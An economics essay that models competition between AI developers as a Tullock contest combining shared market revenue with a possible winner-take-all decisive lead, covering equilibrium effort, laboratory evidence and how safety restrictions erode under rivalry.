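# AI Competition for Market Share and a Decisive Lead: How a Possible Winner-Take-All Prize Intensifies Rivalry

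## Market share and a decisive lead as two rewards for the same effort

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, and they may also be competing for a lead that no rival could ever close. The same spending serves both goals. A firm that trains a better model sells more of it this year and also comes nearer to a permanent lead, if such a lead is possible. A firm's *effort* is the money and computing power it uses to get ahead of its rivals, and the speed it gains by doing less safety work.

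When one firm selling access to a large AI model improves on its rival's, some of the rival's customers switch, and some return when the rival releases a stronger model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have been in roughly this position. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) track the two firms' annualised revenue, meaning recent sales extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic's rose from 1 billion dollars to 9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached 65 billion by the end of July 2026, passing that of OpenAI, which had initially been larger. Customers seem to follow the newest models. According to TechCentral.ie, in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

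Nobody knows whether one of these changes in the lead could be permanent. The leading firm would use its models to build the next ones, the gap would widen every month, and the other firm would never regain the lead. A firm that sees even a ten percent chance of this has a second reason to spend, besides winning this year's customers.

### What makes a lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the strong version of this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it a *decisive strategic advantage*, "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the threshold depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

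A firm can have a lasting lead in view without aiming at anything of the kind. In the weaker, commercial version, the leader gains a market position that its rivals cannot recover. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe how an early lead can feed on itself. The first firm can patent its inventions or keep them secret, its customers face costs if they switch, and it can secure hardware, data and researchers before these run short. Askell and colleagues also cite work on perpetual research races, in which firms compete to stay ahead and there is no finish line. Such races tend to collapse into "leadership monopolies". (They grant that late movers often do better than first movers, so the advantage may not exist in AI.)

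A lead is a *decisive advantage* if it is so large and lasting that rivals can no longer catch up, whether it extends to the whole world or to one market. A decisive advantage in the market for AI software is worth at most that market's profits, while the value of world domination has no sensible upper limit, though a firm may well think it much less likely. Believing that such an advantage is possible is enough to affect a firm's incentives, even if the belief is wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether the winner of a race could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, but warns that worry about this possibility could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

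### From effort to shares and chances

Economists study this kind of rivalry in contest theory. Its basic tool is the *contest success function*, which converts all contestants' efforts into shares of a reward or chances of winning it. A standard version dates to Gordon Tullock's 1980 work. In its simplest form, each firm's share or chance equals its own effort divided by the total effort. If one firm spends 60 and the other 40, the first gets 60 percent of the reward or a 60 percent chance of winning it.

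That 60 percent has two possible meanings, and *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) covers both with one formula, in which a contestant's payoff is *p* times the value of the prize, minus the cost of effort. In a *share contest*, *p* is the fraction of the prize that the contestant receives, so everyone who makes an effort gets something. In a *lottery contest*, *p* is the probability of receiving all of it. For contestants who care only about their average payoff, the two have the same *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no contestant gains by changing its own choice alone. In the laboratory, however, subjects put in more effort when they played for a chance at the whole prize than when they divided it, which is a reason for some caution about treating a ten percent chance of a prize as equivalent to a tenth of it.

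Tullock's rule also has an exponent, which *Dividing the Spoils* (2026) describes as governing "how sharply effort translates into wins". With $d$ for this *decisiveness* and $x_i$ for the effort of firm $i$, the chance of winning is

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^{\,d}}{\sum_j x_j^{\,d}}$$

where the sum runs over all firms. The same lead of 60 to 40 then produces very different odds:

| Decisiveness $d$ | Chance of the firm that spends 60 | Chance of the firm that spends 40 |
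|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| infinite | 100% | 0% |

*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests "rich-rewarding" when the exponent $d$ is above one and "poor-rewarding" when it is below one. In the limiting case of an infinite exponent, which *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) identifies with the all-pay auction, the highest effort wins with certainty and the losers still pay what they bid. At any value of $d$, only the ratio of efforts affects the chances of winning, so if every firm in an industry doubles its spending, each has the same chance as before but less money.

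### The hybrid payoff

An AI firm that can earn both rewards faces a sum of the two. Let $R$ stand for the *revenue pool*, the total market income that firms divide in proportion to their effort. Let $V$ stand for the *prize*, the extra value that goes to one firm alone if it gains a decisive advantage, and $q$ for the firm's *belief*, the probability it gives to there being such a prize to win. The expected payoff of firm $i$ is

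$$\pi_i = R\,\frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j} \;+\; qV\,\frac{x_i^{\,d}}{\sum_j x_j^{\,d}} \;-\; x_i$$

The revenue term has no exponent, so a firm with a few percent more effort earns a few percent more. In the prize term, effort is raised to the power $d$, so a small lead can count for much more. The factor $q$ is the chance that anyone can win the prize, and the firm's own chance of winning it is $q$ times the fraction that follows. The last term is the cost, which the firm bears whatever happens. Anthropic, for example, has committed to paying at least 417 billion dollars for chips and servers, and TechCentral.ie notes that the company owes that money no matter how its business goes.

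Some invented numbers show the size of each part. Suppose the revenue pool is $200 billion, the prize is $1 trillion, each firm's belief is ten percent, decisiveness is 2, and one firm spends $60 billion while the other spends $40 billion.

- The first firm earns 120 billion in revenue and has 69 billion in expected prize money. After its costs, 129 billion remain.
- The second firm earns 80 billion, expects 31 billion from the prize, and keeps 71 billion.

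These levels of effort are not an equilibrium, because both firms would gain by spending more. Spending another billion would bring the first firm about 0.8 billion in revenue and 0.7 billion in expected prize, and the second firm would gain even more by raising its spending.

In this first version the firms go on dividing the whole revenue pool even if one of them wins the prize. That makes sense if the prize comes from a new source, or only after the period in which the firms earn $R$. But a decisive lead could also end the shared market, because the winner takes every customer. The firms then divide $R$ only in the case where no such lead is there to be won, which has probability $1 - q$. This gives the second version:

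$$\pi_i = (1-q)\,R\,\frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j} \;+\; qV\,\frac{x_i^{\,d}}{\sum_j x_j^{\,d}} \;-\; x_i$$

With the same numbers, revenue falls to 108 and 72 billion and the final payoffs fall to 117 and 63 billion. A stronger belief in the prize now raises the prize term and lowers the revenue term.

If the shared market ends, as in the second version, $V$ must cover everything the winner earns afterwards, including sales to its rivals' former customers, which the first version already counts in $R$. Suppose the winner in the second version receives $V$ plus all of $R$. If $d$ equals one, each firm's share of revenue equals its chance of winning, so its expected payoff is the same in both versions. If $d$ is above one, the firm in front does better in the version where the market ends.

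Both formulas simplify considerably. They hold the revenue pool fixed, while You and Bye put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at 30 billion dollars at the start of 2026 and 105 billion by August. Growth alone is not a problem, because the pool can be set to whatever size the market reaches. But the revenue term is too small when a firm's better model brings in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. Some spending also serves mainly one of the two rewards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that serving customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips. Chips that answer customers' requests earn revenue today but do little for next year's model, so the hybrid payoff fits research and training best.

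### Why neither reward is enough alone

When $R$ is zero and $q$ is one, the hybrid payoff includes only the prize, and the competition is a patent race. Several firms pay for research, the first to make the invention gets the patent, and the others get nothing. Economists have modelled such races since the 1970s. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) applies the same results about prizes to both Tullock's contest and Loury's 1979 model of a patent race.

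Several models of the AI race build on this line of work or resemble it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players compete to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. If the system behaves as intended, the leader receives its value minus the follower's market share, which the paper predicts will be close to zero. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, whose model the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises, assume that firms see enormous value in reaching AGI first. Gan lets each laboratory set aside some of its computing power for customers but leaves the income from them out of the payoff, to isolate the incentive to develop faster. That choice is sensible for his question, but it means that his estimate of how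 much the contest adds to speed excludes any effect of competition for customers.

The leading firms' revenues do not look like the outcome of a patent race, in which the losers get nothing. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in second place, took in 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, against about 17 billion at Anthropic. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic books the full value of certain sales through cloud marketplaces, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales, according to *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (Financial Express, 2026). Even with this difference in accounting, OpenAI earned substantial revenue as the runner-up. Its annualised revenue tripled, to over 40 billion dollars, in the year to August 2026, when Anthropic overtook it.

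A pure share contest, with $q$ at zero, fits those accounts much better, but it leaves out anything a firm expects from a permanent lead. Two firms with the same sales prospects would have the same payoff, even if one were convinced that the next two years would settle the industry for good. Some firms do appear to think this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus for the company's stock market listing as describing a plan to "close the loop", so that AI systems improve their own successors, and as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is his paraphrase, and companies have reasons to dwell on risks in a prospectus. Still, such a fear concerns more than next quarter's sales, so a pure share contest does not capture it.

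Askell and colleagues observe that much discussion of AI races assumes a definite endpoint, but they consider the case for one speculative. Development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. A firm can use the belief $q$ to give each possibility a weight. At least one recent experiment offers both rewards. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies collect a payoff every round, and the one with more progress at the end also wins a prize. The other company gets none of the prize but keeps what it has earned.

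### Contested revenue and flat payments

A model can also treat the second-placed firm's income as a flat payment that every surviving firm receives regardless of effort. Suppose each firm in the numerical example received a fixed 80 billion dollars instead of its revenue. The extra billion dollars of effort that brought the first firm 0.8 billion in revenue would now bring it none, leaving only the prize as a reason to spend. Google's advertising income is probably close to a flat payment, at least in the short run, since it does not depend much on whose AI model is best this month. Anthropic has no such business and must compete for nearly all its revenue.

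A flat payment matters once a catastrophe is possible. In Gan's model, arrival dates determine how the commercial prize is allocated, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake. The part of a laboratory's stake that doesn't depend on who arrives first therefore gives it a reason to avoid a catastrophe, but no reason to go faster. Contested revenue is also lost in a catastrophe, but a firm can get more of it by going faster. Modelling second-place income as a flat payment will therefore leave the race unchanged or make it less intense, while the same income intensifies the race if firms have to compete for it.

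## How the two rewards combine to set effort

The two firms that spend 60 and 40 billion dollars in the earlier example can each gain by spending more. They stop at 100 billion each, where another billion dollars of effort brings in exactly one billion. Finding this stopping point takes a little calculus and is easiest when the firms have the same costs, skill and belief in the prize.

### The equilibrium for equal firms

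A firm gains from extra effort as long as the last dollar it spends brings in more than a dollar. Write $X$ for the total effort of all firms, so that firm $i$ earns revenue of $R\,x_i/X$. If it raises its effort slightly while its rivals hold theirs fixed, its revenue grows at the rate

$$R\,\frac{X - x_i}{X^2}$$

Now let all $n$ firms spend the same amount $x$. Total effort is then $nx$, and the rate becomes

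$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{R}{x}$$

The expected prize works the same way, except that effort enters with the power $d$. Write $Y$ for the sum of all the terms $x_j^{\,d}$. A small rise in effort then increases the firm's expected prize at the rate

$$qV\,\frac{d\,x_i^{\,d-1}\,(Y - x_i^{\,d})}{Y^2}$$

and when all firms spend $x$, this comes to

$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{d\,qV}{x}$$

At the stopping point the two rates add up to one, the cost of a dollar of effort. Solving for $x$ gives the equilibrium effort of each firm:

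$$x^* = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,\bigl(R + d\,qV\bigr)$$

If a decisive lead would end the shared market, $(1-q)R$ takes the place of $R$.

When the revenue pool is zero, the formula reduces to a standard result about Tullock's contest. *From Monopoly to Competition* gives each contestant's equilibrium payoff as the prize multiplied by $\frac{1}{n} - \frac{(n-1)d}{n^2}$, where the first term is an equal chance of winning and the second is the effort given above. With two contestants, each contestant's effort is $d/4$ of the prize, which *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2015) also states.

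Each firm spends less when it has more rivals, but together the firms spend more. With $n$ firms, their total effort is $(n-1)/n$ of $R + d\,qV$, which is half for two firms, two thirds for three and nine tenths for ten.

### Three firms and a five percent chance

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three firms share a revenue pool of 90 billion dollars and none of them believes in a prize. Each spends 2/9 of the pool, or 20 billion, and earns 30 billion in revenue. Then all three come to believe there is a five percent chance of a prize worth 3,600 billion. The expected prize is 180 billion, twice the revenue pool, and effort triples if decisiveness is 1. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

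| Situation | Effort of each firm | Total effort | Expected income of each firm | Expected profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | 20 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| With the prize, $d = 1$ | 60 | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| With the prize, $d = 1.5$ | 80 | 240 | 90 | 10 |

A one percent rise in effort provides an easy check on the table. If a firm with a third of the market spends one percent more, its revenue rises by only about two thirds of a percent, because its share is its effort divided by total effort, which also rises. Without a prize, this gain is worth 0.2 billion, which equals the cost of a one percent increase on an effort of 20 billion. With a prize and $d = 1$, the same percentage gain applies to an expected income of 90 billion, so the firm gains 0.6 billion, which supports an effort of 60 billion. At $d = 1.5$, its chance of winning rises by one percent, which adds 0.6 billion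 to the 0.2 billion from customers and supports an effort of 80 billion.

Each firm takes a large risk to earn its expected profit. With $d = 1$, it spends 60 billion and earns 30 billion from customers. It believes there is a 95 percent chance that there is no prize to win, in which case it loses 30 billion. Its expected profit of 30 billion comes entirely from the five percent chance that there is one. An observer who looked only at the firms' accounts would see an industry spending 180 billion to compete for a market of 90 billion, and might conclude that its managers had miscalculated.

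The prize contributes as much to effort as revenue does when $d\,qV$ equals $R$, or

$$q = \frac{R}{dV}$$

In the example, the prospect of a decisive advantage accounts for half of a firm's effort even if the firm puts its probability at only 2.5 percent when decisiveness $d$ is 1, or about 1.7 percent when $d$ is 1.5. Each further percentage point of probability adds 8 billion to every firm's effort at $d = 1$ and 12 billion at $d = 1.5$. Only the product $qV$ matters, so a one percent chance of 18,000 billion has the same effect as a five percent chance of 3,600 billion. This makes the formula sensitive to guesses about very large prizes, such as world domination.

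If the prize ends the shared market, each firm spends 59 billion instead of 60 at $d = 1$, and 79 instead of 80 at $d = 1.5$. The difference is small because the firms give that outcome only a five percent chance. If $dV$ were smaller than $R$, a stronger belief in the prize could lower effort in this version, because the firms would expect to lose a shared market worth more to them than the prize that replaced it. A prize that includes the winner's later sales to all customers is unlikely to be that small.

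### How much depends on Tullock's rule

The numbers depend on the contest success function, so it matters why economists use Tullock's. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists three conditions. First, a contestant's chance of winning rises with its own effort and falls with any rival's. Second, the odds between two contestants do not depend on a third. Third, if everyone multiplies their effort by the same factor, nobody's chance changes. Earlier work by Skaperdas and by Clark and Riis proved that only Tullock's rule meets all three, with a separate skill factor for each contestant if they differ.

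The condition on multiplied efforts is the most open to doubt in AI. If a decisive advantage requires some minimum level of capability, three laboratories may make the prize attainable for the first time by all doubling their spending. Their chances relative to one another would stay the same, but $q$ would rise. Because the formula holds $q$ fixed, it would then underestimate how much each firm's effort leads the others to increase theirs.

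A formula with one simultaneous choice of effort may also not describe a race that takes years. He and colleagues cite Baye and Hoppe, who identified conditions under which patent races and innovation tournaments are strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest. A firm that sets its research budget at the start and then waits to see who finishes first fits such conditions well, but a laboratory that revises its budget every quarter in response to rivals' releases fits them less well.

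### Why winner-take-all rewards need not raise effort

It is tempting to explain the jump from 20 to 60 billion by the fact that the prize goes to one firm alone. At $d = 1$ this is wrong. The revenue share and the chance of winning are then the same fraction, $x_i/X$, so the payoff becomes

$$\pi_i = (R + qV)\,\frac{x_i}{X} - x_i$$

which is the payoff of an ordinary share contest over a pool of $R + qV$. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, the 180 billion of expected prize has the same effect as 180 billion of additional sales.

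Suppose total revenue stays at 90 billion, but 30 billion of it goes to a single firm drawn by lottery, perhaps because one large customer signs an exclusive contract. The firms divide the other 60 billion as before. If the chance of winning the contract is proportional to effort, each firm's effort is 2/9 of 60 billion plus 2/9 of 30 billion, or 20 billion, the same as when they shared the whole 90 billion. Turning the entire pool into a lottery would make the firms' incomes far more unequal, but it would also leave effort at 20 billion.

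Effort does rise if the contract is more decisive than the market it replaces. With $d = 1.5$ for the 30 billion contract, each firm spends 23.3 billion. In the larger example, the bigger total stake raises effort from 20 to 60 billion, and decisiveness raises it from 60 to 80 billion. A policy that only split a given prize among several firms in proportion to their effort would therefore remove the second increase but not the first.

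Baranski and Goel (2025) reach the same conclusion in *The effect of competition in contests* for rank-order contests, where the highest effort earns the top prize and the next highest earns the second prize. When all contestants are equal and know it, and each unit of effort costs the same, making the prizes more unequal has no effect on average effort. Three firms would spend 30 billion each on average whether first, second and third place earned 90, 0 and 0 billion or 45, 45 and 0 billion. This holds only if last place earns nothing, because every firm would receive at least the last-place income regardless of its effort.

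Their result changes when contestants know their own ability but not that of their rivals. Moving money to the top prize then always raises average effort, provided each extra unit of effort costs no more than the last. Even a little uncertainty about ability is enough. An efficient contestant expects to beat less efficient ones, so it expects to receive most of what the organiser adds to the top prize. AI laboratories keep their research methods secret and cannot be sure how efficient their rivals are, so the winner-take-all form may itself raise effort somewhat. But the costs of AI research may rise steeply, as when a laboratory that already has most of the available chips tries to buy the rest. Baranski and Goel report from work by Fang, Noe and Strack that more unequal prizes reduce effort when costs rise in this way and contestants are equal.

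### How decisive a prize can be before firms drop out

At $d = 1.5$ each firm in the example has an expected profit of 10 billion. As decisiveness grows further, effort goes on rising while expected income stays at 90 billion, and at $d = 1.75$ effort reaches 90 billion and profit is zero. Beyond that point a firm would do better to spend nothing at all. In general, the firms stay in only if an equal share of the total stake covers their effort:

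$$\frac{R + qV}{n} \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,\bigl(R + d\,qV\bigr)$$

Rearranging gives the limit on decisiveness:

$$d \;\le\; \frac{R + n\,qV}{(n-1)\,qV} \;=\; \frac{n}{n-1} + \frac{R}{(n-1)\,qV}$$

The term $n/(n-1)$ is the limit on how decisive the prize can be when firms compete for it alone, and it equals 1.5 for three firms. Revenue adds 0.25 to this limit in the example, because each firm earns 30 billion from the shared market and spends only 20 billion in effort to win it. The remaining 10 billion can cover losses in the race for the prize. The larger the revenue pool is relative to the expected prize, the more decisive the prize can be before any firm leaves.

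We can also treat the two rewards as one contest over $R + qV$ and average their decisiveness. In the example, a third of the stake has a decisiveness of 1 and two thirds have a decisiveness of $d$, so at $d = 1.75$ the average is 1.5, the limit for a pure prize. The hybrid payoff then looks just like a single contest whose decisiveness the firms do not know in advance. Heijnen and Schoonbeek (2019), in *Rent-seeking with uncertain discriminatory power*, studied such a contest between two players and found a unique equilibrium whether both, neither or only one of them knew how decisive it was. Two AI firms with a hybrid payoff may therefore also face only one equilibrium, at least at moderate levels of $d$.

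The limit also falls as the number of firms rises. For the same revenue pool and expected prize, the limit is 2.5 with two firms, 1.75 with three, 1.5 with four and about 1.4 with five. If decisiveness is 2 and three firms all followed the formula, each would spend 100 billion for an expected income of 90 billion, an expected loss of 10 billion. If one firm stays out, the other two each spend 112.5 billion and make an expected profit of 22.5 billion. The third firm would then lose money at any level of effort. A more decisive prize can therefore reduce the number of firms competing, even before any firm wins it.

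This limit is necessary, but it does not guarantee an equilibrium. It only compares the equilibrium effort with spending nothing, and a firm could instead give up on the prize and spend just enough to keep some customers. Suppose the prize in the example is worth only 200 billion, so that the expected prize is 10 billion, and decisiveness is 5, which is within the limit of 6. The formula gives each firm an effort of 31 billion and a profit of 2.2 billion. But a firm that cuts its effort to 13 billion while its rivals stay at 31 billion almost certainly loses the prize and still makes 2.6 billion, nearly all of it from customers. The equal efforts are therefore not an equilibrium. In the main example, where the prize is much larger, cutting back does not raise a firm's profit at $d = 1.5$ or even at 1.75, because rivals who spend 80 or 90 billion each leave too little revenue for a small competitor.

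No simple limit is available for firms that differ in skill. Research by He and colleagues covers contests for a single prize in which each contestant has its own skill and its own exponent. It examines how hard it is to compute whether there is an equilibrium in which every contestant chooses one definite level of effort. The difficulty depends on how many contestants have an exponent above 1 and up to 2. When there are many, the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method for solving it that stays fast as the number of contestants grows. The calculation is feasible for three or four AI laboratories, but it may show that no such equilibrium exists.

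### When the highest effort almost always wins

Above the limit, equal contestants competing only for a prize have no single level of effort on which they can all settle. When two firms compete with decisiveness above 2 and both spend a moderate amount, one can win almost surely by spending somewhat more. The other responds, and spending rises until it uses up the whole expected prize. One firm then does better by spending nothing. But its rival can then win with a tiny amount, which the first firm could beat by spending slightly more.

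The equilibrium in such cases is *mixed*, meaning that each contestant picks its effort at random with certain probabilities so that its rivals cannot predict it. Ewerhart showed that a contestant chooses only from an infinite list of separate amounts that shrink towards zero. At a decisiveness of 2.5, a contestant spends 56 percent of the prize's value with a probability of 89 percent, 7 percent of its value with a probability of 9 percent, and even smaller amounts otherwise. Ewerhart describes efforts of, say, 30 percent as "halfhearted" and wasteful, because they are too low against a determined opponent and needlessly high against a timid one.

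On average, the contestants' combined spending then equals the value of the prize, and their expected profit is zero. In a single contest, the total can be well above or below that value. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* concludes that the group spends more than the prize is worth about as often as it spends less. Ewerhart's results differ when decisiveness is not far above 2. In his example at 2.5, both contestants choose the high amount 79 percent of the time, and when they do, their combined spending is 111 percent of the prize's value. As decisiveness grows, the gaps between the possible amounts shrink and the amounts cover a wider range. In the limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which each of two contestants is equally likely to spend any amount between nothing and the full value of the prize.

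Revenue probably weakens this effect, because a firm that has given up on the prize can still earn money from sales. A small lead in AI also seems unlikely to make winning almost certain. Research involves luck, and a laboratory that spends ten percent more than its rival may still pursue the wrong idea. This luck keeps decisiveness low, and with enough of it, even a contest that the best performer wins outright has an equilibrium in which each firm chooses a definite level of effort.

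### Three ways of awarding a prize in the laboratory

Cason and colleagues used luck in this way in an experiment that tested the effect of decisiveness and the equivalence of lotteries and shares. They recruited 144 Purdue University undergraduates for twelve sessions of twelve students each. In every period, the computer paired the students at random and gave each 100 experimental francs, which they could use to buy effort from 0 to 100 and compete for a prize of 100 francs. The cost rose with the square of the effort, so an effort of 50 cost 25 francs and an effort of 100 cost all 100. The computer then multiplied each student's effort by a random number to obtain a performance.

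Each student played 20 periods under each of three rules: the better performer took the whole prize, a lottery awarded it with chances proportional to performance, or the two students split it in proportion to performance. In half the sessions the random number lay between 0.5 and 1.5 ("low luck" in the table), and in the other half it lay between 0 and 2 ("high luck"). Payoffs are in francs and exclude the initial 100.

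| Rule | Luck | Predicted effort | Average effort | Predicted payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer wins | low | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Best performer wins | high | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Lottery | low | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Lottery | high | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 |
| Proportional shares | low | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Proportional shares | high | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 |

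Decisiveness affected effort in the predicted direction. Students made the greatest effort when the better performer was sure to win, and more luck reduced effort under all three rules, though only slightly when they shared the prize. With low luck, moving from proportional shares to a prize for the best performer raised average effort by only 38 percent, while theory predicted that it would double, mainly because students already made far more effort than predicted when they shared the prize. If firms behave in the same way, the formula exaggerates the difference between a decisive prize and a shared market, and understates how hard firms compete when only customers are at stake.

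Students put in more effort under the lottery than when they shared the prize, by 13 percent if luck was low and 9 percent if it was high. They also earned less on average under the lottery, and their payoffs varied more. Still, the difference in effort was small compared with the overspending under both rules.

To find out why, Cason and colleagues asked the students to compete for a prize of zero francs. Almost 60 percent paid for some effort, evidently because they wanted to win. The 15 students who made the most effort for the zero prize also spent about nine points more than the others under all three rules. The desire to win was most strongly associated with effort in the lottery, where students also overspent the most. Risk-averse students spent less under every rule, and the difference was again largest in the lottery. A simple test of attitudes to unequal pay did not help explain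 effort.

The students earned only 24.50 dollars on average in about 90 minutes, and no contest combined a shared market with a prize. A company's directors and shareholders may also restrain a manager who wants to win for its own sake. Still, if the people who run an AI company value being first for its own sake, their $V$ is larger than any estimate of future profits. In the three-firm example with $d = 1$, a ten percent higher $V$ would add 4 billion dollars to each firm's effort.

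## What happens when firms disagree about the prize

In the calculations so far, every firm had the same belief in the prize, but the people who run and fund AI companies disagree about whether any lead could become permanent. A firm has to choose its effort before anyone knows the answer, so its effort depends on its own belief $q$, whether or not the prize exists.

When the prize is many times larger than the revenue pool, small differences in how likely firms think it is have large effects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two firms share a revenue pool of 100 billion dollars and that the possible prize is worth 6,000 billion. A firm that sees a five percent chance that the prize exists competes for an expected 300 billion on top of its revenue, while a firm that sees no chance competes only for revenue.

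Evidence will rarely settle a disagreement between a firm that puts the chance that the prize exists at zero and one that puts it at five percent. Suppose the second firm thinks that if the prize exists, someone will win it within ten years, with each year equally likely. After five years without a winner, its estimate should fall only to about 2.6 percent. The expected prize would then be 154 billion, which is still larger than the revenue pool.

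### A believer and a sceptic

If decisiveness is 1, the case of two firms with different beliefs has a simple solution. Write $v_i = R + q_iV$ for everything that firm $i$ thinks it is competing for, or its stake. The last dollar of effort brings firm 1 an expected $v_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)^2$ and firm 2 an expected $v_2x_1/(x_1+x_2)^2$. Both amounts equal one dollar in equilibrium, so the firms' efforts are in the same proportion as their stakes, and

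$$x_1 = \frac{v_1^2\,v_2}{(v_1+v_2)^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{v_1\,v_2^2}{(v_1+v_2)^2}$$

When the firms' stakes are equal, each firm spends a quarter of its stake, as in the formula for equal firms. The table gives results for firms A and B in billions of dollars. The last two columns show revenue minus effort, which is each firm's profit if nobody wins a prize.

| Who believes in the prize | Effort of A | Effort of B | Total effort | B's market share | A's profit without a prize | B's profit without a prize |
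|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Only A | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% | 16 | 4 |
| Both firms | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% | −50 | −50 |

When only A believes in the prize, B cuts its spending even though A is spending far more. If B kept spending $25 billion, its last dollar would bring in only 81 cents of revenue, because A's $64 billion makes each point of market share more expensive. B could win back half the market by matching that spending, but it would then lose $14 billion.

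B's retreat also limits how much A wants to spend. Total effort equals $v_1v_2/(v_1+v_2)$, which is always less than the smaller of the two stakes. If A expected a prize of 10,000 billion instead of 300 billion, the two firms would still spend only 99 billion between them, about half of what two believers would spend competing for the 300 billion prize. A lone believer therefore produces only a moderate race. With the 300 billion prize, A has 80 billion in revenue and 64 billion in costs, so an outsider might see only a successful company.

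B's owners will probably be unhappy with this. Their market share has fallen from half to a fifth and their profit from 25 billion to 4 billion, and they may wonder whether A knows something they don't. A's 80 percent market share is poor evidence that it does, since A's spending would produce that share whether or not the prize exists. But the share could easily look like the beginning of a decisive lead.

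If B's owners come to give the prize even a one percent chance, B's effort about doubles, from 16 to 33 billion. A then raises its effort to 82 billion because B is a more serious competitor, and total effort rises from 80 to 114 billion. If B's owners remain certain that there is no prize, 16 billion is still their best choice, even though B loses market share.

### When careful developers match reckless ones

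The sceptic falls back because effort costs money. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a very different result when developers compete by removing restrictions instead. In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology, for example by limiting what an AI system may do on its own. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and so improve the player's chance of winning, but loosening them beyond some unknown level causes a catastrophe that hits every player.

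Let $x_i$ now stand for how loose player $i$'s restrictions are, $x_{\max}$ for the loosest that any player chooses, and $F(x_{\max})$ for the probability that this is loose enough to cause the catastrophe. If a catastrophe costs each player 1, and winning is worth $w_i$ to player $i$, the player's expected payoff is

$$\bigl[1-F(x_{\max})\bigr]\,\frac{x_i^{\,d}}{\sum_j x_j^{\,d}}\,w_i \;-\; F(x_{\max})$$

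A player with tighter restrictions than a rival can loosen them to the rival's level without adding any risk, because the probability of a catastrophe already depends on the rival. Loosening them also raises the player's chance of winning. So whenever the players settle on definite choices, they must all choose the same level, even if one values winning ten times as much as another.

Whether firms stay at a given level of restrictions depends on the firm that values winning most. No firm gains by tightening restrictions alone, and this firm has the strongest reason to loosen them further, so if it prefers to stay, the others do too.

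Polborn works through an example in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. With two players and a decisiveness of 3, his formula gives the following probabilities of a catastrophe, taking the safest equilibrium in each case:

- If both players value winning at one percent of what a catastrophe would cost them, the probability is 0.7 percent.
- If one of them values it at ten percent, the probability is 6.7 percent.
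- If both value it at ten percent, the probability is still 6.7 percent.

One eager firm causes the entire increase, and a second adds nothing. In the contest over spending, however, the second firm to believe in the prize has a much larger effect than the first, raising total spending from $80 billion to $200 billion.

This difference arises because Polborn's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that loosening restrictions costs nothing, so a player who holds back saves no money. The second is that the riskiest player alone determines the danger, so a player gains no safety by holding back when a rival does not. Polborn also considers a version in which the activity is a costly investment. Players with similar valuations still choose the same level, but a player who values winning much less than the others may choose a lower one, as the sceptic does. If each player's restrictions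 instead reduced the total danger, a careful player would have some reason to keep its own even if its rivals dropped theirs.

A player must also want to win at least a little. Polborn gives Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, as an example of someone who did not. When Compton first heard that the bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind. He later agreed to continue if the chance was below about three in a million. Unlike Compton at first, a sceptical AI firm still wants to compete, because it wants customers. Polborn notes that his formula can describe shares of a benefit as well as chances of winning it, so it can include a firm that competes only for revenue.

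AI firms compete both by buying chips and by cutting safety testing. A firm sceptical of the prize saves billions of dollars if it buys fewer chips. But if it keeps a month of safety testing that its rival has dropped, it saves nothing, loses a month of sales and remains exposed to whatever the rival's system does. The sceptic may therefore spend much less than the believer while taking the same shortcuts. This probably overstates the pressure to cut testing somewhat, because Polborn's model leaves out the customers a firm can lose and the lawsuits it can face when a faulty product causes harm far short of a catastrophe.

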